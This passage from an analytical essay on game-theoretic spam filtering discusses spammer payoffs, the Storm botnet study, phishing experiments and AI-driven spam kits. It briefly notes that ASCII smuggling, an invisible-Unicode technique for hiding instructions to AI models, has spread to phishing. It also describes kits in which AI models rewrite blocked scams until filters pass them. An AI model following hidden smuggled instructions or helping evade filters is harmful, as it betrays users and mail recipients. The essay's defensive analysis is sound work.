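The second and third rows show a large benefit from making the simulated attack random. But the second row uses a weak version of adversarial training, which normally uses a many-step attack, so the comparison overstates the new method's advantage. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), a companion paper, shows that an attacker can also target a Bayesian model's reported uncertainty. A filter that sends messages it is unsure about to a human reviewer would need to guard against such attacks.

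### The equilibrium theorists' reply

John Harsanyi, who introduced Bayesian games in 1967, answered Kadane and Larkey in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). He argued that giving up equilibrium means "throwing away an important piece of information", namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He added that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect each other to be completely rational.

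The small game bears him out to some extent. The filter decided to be lenient because it assumed that spammers' guesses about its strictness were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A spammer who could follow the filter's reasoning would know that it had chosen leniency. If the filter takes this into account, its decision changes, and it keeps changing with every further step:

| What the filter thinks spammers expect | Chance of disguise | Filter's best choice |
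|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 1/3 | Lenient |
| Leniency, because they followed the first step | 2/3 | Strict |
| Strictness, because they followed the second step | 0 | Lenient |
| Leniency, because they followed the third step | 2/3 | Strict |

More steps of reasoning don't bring the filter closer to an answer. Ríos Insua and colleagues would stop at the level where the designer has no more information, and use a distribution there that favours no particular value. That rule is sensible when evidence runs out, but here the choice between lenient and strict depends entirely on whether the designer stops after an odd or even number of steps.

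The number of steps would stop mattering if spammers' average guess were 0.4, because the filter would then be indifferent. The filter is also strict with probability 0.4 in the Bayesian equilibrium. The equilibrium is the only expectation that still holds once the other side learns of it, which is roughly what Harsanyi meant by the information in mutual rationality. Adversarial risk analysis has a similar idea, called mirror equilibrium, in which each side models the other as reasoning the same way it does. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026), a study of convoys choosing routes through hostile territory, suggests using it instead of counting steps when the opponent is also uncertain and learning.

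How much the filter stands to lose depends on whether spammers find out what it does. These are its average losses if k really is uniform between 0 and 6:

| Filter | Spammers guess as the filter assumed | Spammers learn how strict it is |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient, from the first step | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Strict 40% of the time, from the equilibrium | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| Strict 70% of the time, for spammers who are watching | 1.90 | 1.70 |

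The lenient filter does slightly better than the alternatives if its assumption is right, but it loses twice as much as predicted if spammers learn that it is lenient. Leniency is better than being strict 70% of the time only if the chance of discovery is below one in eight. The chance is probably much higher, because spammers can send test messages.

But adversarial risk analysis lets the filter's designer account for this. If the designer thinks discovery is as likely as not, the best filter is strict 65% of the time, with an expected loss of 1.80. The calculation needs no common prior, and the spammers who haven't discovered the filter's strictness needn't be playing an equilibrium. So the reply succeeds against a filter designed for spammers who guess blindly, but much less well against one designed on the assumption that some of them investigate.

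The filter of Naveiro and colleagues may have a similar weakness. It assumes that every spammer chooses the best available change, so it treats a message that no such spammer would send as more likely to be legitimate. Suppose a message is ten times as common in unaltered spam as in legitimate mail, half of all mail is spam, and the simulated spammer leaves this message unchanged in only 2% of draws. If the simulated spammer never turns other spam into this message, the odds that it is spam fall from 10 to 1 to 0.2 to 1, and the filter delivers it. A spammer could exploit this by sending spam unaltered. The published results cover only mail that the simulated spammer had the chance to alter, so they don't show how often this would work. A designer could reduce the risk by assuming that some spammers never alter anything. If a tenth of them don't, the odds in this example rise to about 1.2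 to 1, just enough to block the message if the filter gives both kinds of error equal weight.

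## What is known of real spammers' payoffs and behaviour

The filters in the last section depended on guesses about what spammers gain, what they lose by disguising their messages, and what they expect. There is some evidence on each, and the best comes from researchers who worked inside a spammer's network.

### What spam costs and what it earns

Rao and Reiley estimated in 2012 that spam cost society about $20 billion a year and earned spammers about $200 million in revenue. They described this as a loss of $100 for every $1 of spammer profit, but the loss per dollar of profit must be higher, because profit is less than revenue.

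A ratio of 100 to 1 between others' losses and spammers' earnings doesn't by itself rule out zero-sum models, because the units of a payoff are arbitrary. If every event that earned spammers $1 cost everyone else exactly $100, dividing the losses by 100 would give a zero-sum game with the same best responses. A better argument against zero-sum models is that the losses don't rise and fall with spammers' sales. Providers pay for filters whether or not anyone buys anything, and blocking a legitimate message hurts its sender and reader without helping a spammer. Rao and Reiley note that economies of scale in spam prevention helped concentrate email among a few large providers, which suggests that prevention costs a lot.

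The $20 billion is also a total, so we can't work out from it the harm from one more delivered spam or from one more lost legitimate message. Designing a filter requires both figures, which are 5 and 2 in the small game.

### Inside the Storm botnet

Estimates of spammers' revenue rest on a few measurements. For one, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (*Spamalytics*, 2008) infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control). Storm's central servers passed orders through intermediary machines to the "workers" that sent the spam. The researchers ran eight of these intermediaries and changed the links in the spam that passed through them, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' website. The spam would have gone out through other intermediaries anyway.

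They followed three campaigns in March and April 2008. One advertised an online pharmacy, and the other two tried to get people to install Storm by presenting it as software for viewing an electronic postcard.

| | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
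| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Purchases or installations | 28 | 316 | 225 |

The pharmacy received one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million messages. The copied site showed an error at the checkout, so some of the payments might have failed.

The 28 orders came to $2,731.88. The researchers estimated that the whole campaign earned about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when it was active, because their machines handled roughly 1.5% of the botnet. Storm would have earned $3.5 million a year if it had sent pharmacy spam continuously. A researcher at IBM had put Storm's earnings at "millions and millions of dollars every day".

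Kanich and colleagues called the yearly figure speculative. It rests on only 28 sales, a count that could easily occur by chance if the true average were anywhere from 19 to 40. That uncertainty alone means the yearly figure could be anywhere from $2.3 million to $5.1 million. Kanich and colleagues also strongly warned other researchers against using their conversion rates for any other campaign.

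### What a delivered message is worth

The pharmacy campaign brought in $7.86 per million messages sent. Pharmacies of this kind typically paid spammers a commission of 40% to 50%, which leaves the spammer with $4 at most. The campaign would be profitable if sending cost $2 per million, as Reshef and Solan assumed in their model of spam volume, but it would lose money heavily at the going price for hiring someone to send spam, which was just under $80 per million.

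Because Storm kept sending pharmacy spam, Kanich and colleagues suspected that its owners ran the campaign themselves and didn't pay the market price for sending it. The pharmacy campaign also had almost the same mix of target addresses as the postcard campaign, which only the owners had a reason to send. If the owners did run the pharmacy campaign, their main cost was labour, which the researchers guessed at two or three good programmers.

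These are values per message sent, whereas the models use the value of a message that reaches an inbox. The researchers couldn't count how many messages reached recipients' inboxes. In their test accounts, one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail, while one in 760 got past a commercial filter at their university. If every recipient had been as well protected as Gmail's users, only about 24,000 messages would have reached an inbox, and 44% of them would have led to a visit, which is implausibly high. Most of the visitors probably had weaker filters, although some may have looked in their spam folders.

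The value of delivery therefore remains very uncertain. If the spammer kept half the revenue, a message in the inbox was worth about 6 cents at Gmail's rate of delivery and 0.3 cents at the university's. If every message that a mail server accepted reached an inbox, each was worth less than 0.002 cents. The highest of these estimates is about 3,500 times the lowest.

The value of spam also differs between campaigns by the same sender. The two postcard campaigns succeeded about once in 230,000 messages, about fifty times as often as the pharmacy campaign, and each success gave Storm another computer instead of a commission. These differences support giving a filter a prior over several types of spammer, but they are little help in choosing that prior.

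The nearest recent figures are for phishing. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) tested personalised phishing emails on 101 people in four groups. In the control group, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that AI produced without help, and 56% for AI with some human involvement. The gap between the control group and the rest is too large to be luck, but with about 25 people in each group, the study can't show whether AI is slightly better or worse than an expert. According to the paper's economic analysis, automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

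That result doesn't update the $200 million estimate, which covered spam in general, but it does mean that a filter's model of a phisher's payoffs shouldn't be based on a 2008 pharmacy campaign.

### What disguise costs

In most of the models, the spammer pays for each change to each message, but in Storm another variation cost almost nothing once the software had been written. Storm's servers sent out templates, from which each worker generated a different message for every address on its list.

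Spammers can now buy ready-made toolkits. Varonis, a company that sells security software, describes one in *SpamGPT* that costs $5,000 and lets one person do work that used to take a team of skilled developers. *SpamGPT Amps Up Enterprise Email Security Threats* (Security Boulevard, 2025) reported that it was on sale in underground forums. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, November 2026) described a newer kit, which Varonis had also examined. It costs $6,000, tests scam emails against spam filters, and has AI models rewrite the blocked ones until they get through. Spread over 60 million messages, the price is a hundredth of a cent per message, before any charge for using the models.

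These are asking prices, which don't show how many spammers have bought the kits or how well the kits work. Varonis also has an interest in making the threat sound serious. But researchers at Columbia University found that AI now generates more than half of ordinary spam, while its use in more advanced attacks was at an earlier stage.

If k, the cost of disguise, falls from 1 to 0.1 in the small game, the filter still loses 2, but it has to be strict more often, so the part of that loss that comes from lost legitimate mail rises from 1.5 to 1.95. By this calculation, a lower k mostly harms honest senders and their readers.

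Software is only part of k, however. A disguised message may also persuade fewer people. No figure here measures that loss. The phishing experiment suggests that AI models can write as persuasively as experts, but it compared ways of writing an email, not an email before and after a rewrite to get past a filter. **So the evidence gives a rough price for producing disguised mail and says almost nothing about how many customers the disguise loses.**

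Some disguises still cost real money each time. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of addresses that send spam, describes "snowshoe" spammers who constantly buy new domains and internet addresses. They follow many of the same technical rules as legitimate senders, so their mail looks respectable until the addresses end up on a blocklist and have to be replaced. How much this costs depends on how quickly blocklists add the addresses. In the models, by contrast, the filter can make disguise less useful but can't make it more expensive.

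### What spammers can see

Storm's workers reported whether the recipient's mail server had accepted each message, but not whether the message then went to the inbox or the junk folder. The operators could see that Hotmail refused most of their spam. Gmail accepted much of it and then filed it as junk, which looked to the operators like success. A provider thus has some control over what spammers learn, and Storm's operators were somewhere between the spammers of the static games and those of the Stackelberg games.

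Newer tools move spammers closer to the Stackelberg case. According to TechRadar, SpamGPT sends test messages before a campaign starts and checks whether they arrived in the inbox or the spam folder. These tests show what happened to a few messages in a few test accounts, but they don't reveal the filter's weights, and the results may not carry over to other accounts if the filter adapts to each customer's mail.

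Spammers can also work out a blocklist's rules by watching which of their machines get blocked. *A game theoretic model and empirical analysis of spammer strategies* (Parameswaran, Rui and colleagues, 2010) models a spammer who does this and then tries to send as much spam as possible. It compares the model with data from blocklist organisations. According to Quarterman, in *Economic Incentives for Cooperation to Fight Spam*, the data came from the Composite Blocking List and showed how much spam each of thousands of internet addresses sent over time.

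Parameswaran and colleagues found evidence that spammers used several strategies. They concluded that blocklists could reduce spam by examining a longer history of each machine's behaviour. This might work because, if a list keeps only a short history, a spammer can send a burst of spam from a machine, pause until its record is clean and start again. This strategy is similar to looking harmless first in the two-round game, and a longer history makes it less rewarding.

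They wrote that some predictions seemed consistent with the data but that the model left considerable room for change. Strategy is also hard to infer from spam volume, because hijacked computers start and stop for reasons that no spammer planned. Storm's workers stayed connected to the researchers' machines for only 40 minutes on average. A typical worker also went on and off the Composite Blocking List five times, and Kanich and colleagues thought much of this came from glitches in the list's maintenance. Even if the strategies are real, finding several of them is equally consistent with each spammer randomising and with there being several types of spammer who each use one strategy.

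### Whether spammers care about delivery

Martijn Grooten, who ran Virus Bulletin's anti-spam tests, doubted in 2013 that most spammers were playing this sort of game. The Register had asked him about the filter that Wang, Liu and Chawla trained on a repeated game. He thought it might work if every spammer kept adapting to filters, but said that real spammers send spam by the millions "apparently without much thought about delivery rates".

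He argued that much of that spam is easy to block because it comes from a hijacked home computer, has broken headers, links to compromised websites or repeats text that providers have already collected in spam traps (addresses that exist only to catch spam). He also objected that the researchers seemed to think of filters as fixed programs with occasional updates, when most filters update themselves in real time. He allowed that their approach might help with some niche kinds of spam.

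The Storm botnet's software varied every message to get past filters, which took some thought. But mail servers accepted only 24% of its pharmacy messages. Hotmail refused most of them, yet it was the most common destination on Storm's lists, with 8.5% of the addresses. The operators had reports of these failures and apparently didn't act on them. An outside observer can't tell from this whether they were careless or maximising profit, because removing bad addresses takes effort, and a spammer who cares only about profit won't bother if an extra message costs practically nothing.

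Grooten's objection is about how common each type of spammer is, which the Bayesian models can accommodate. His bulk senders behave like the expensive type in the hidden-cost game, who never disguises anything. They can send nearly all spam and still account for a minority of what gets past the filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careless senders account for 95% of spam and a filter stops 99.9% of theirs, but only 90% of what careful senders send. Of every million spam messages, 950 from careless senders and 5,000 from careful ones get through, so careful senders supply 84% of the spam that people see.

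Evidence from 2026 shows that careful senders exist and can work on a large scale. A kit that tests and rewrites messages is useful only to spammers who think about delivery. In September, Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026) reported for Microsoft, in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, that phishers had adopted a technique previously known for hiding instructions to AI models and were using it to hide words from email filters.

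The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026) cites Microsoft's report that the campaign sent between 1 million and 2.37 million messages each weekday and almost none at weekends. At least 100 billion spam messages are sent every day, so the campaign's busiest day was about 0.002% of the total. Grooten could still be right about most spam in 2026, but his conclusion that game theory may add nothing is harder to defend, because his argument leaves out the spam that is hardest to stop.

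### How fast each side adapts

Filters can react to a sender's address within hours. Of the 40,864 Storm workers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the Composite Blocking List at some point. Most of these were on it before the researchers saw them receive any orders, and half of the others were listed within an hour and a half of that. At most of the domains that Storm targeted, a worker's deliveries succeeded less often after it was listed.

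Reacting to a new disguise may take longer. According to The Hacker News, the phishing campaign began in early February 2026, peaked on February 26, stayed at a high volume for roughly three months and dropped sharply after May 15. These dates do not establish that filters took three months to react. Filters may have detected the trick much earlier while the phishers carried on, or the phishers may have stopped for other reasons.

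Automatic rewriting could cut spammers' delay in responding to a filter to the time a test takes. This affects the choice of model, because Zrnic and colleagues showed that the slower side in effect moves first. If filters update in real time, as Grooten said, and spammers rewrite a message as soon as it fails a test, neither side clearly moves first.

The repeated games also depend on how patient spammers are, and there is only slight evidence about this. Most people who visited Storm's pharmacy did so within a day of the message being sent, but 10% took between a week and a month, so a spammer who wanted all the revenue had to keep the website running for weeks. That takes some patience, but waiting for money from messages already sent is easier than sending harmless mail now in the hope of fooling a filter later.
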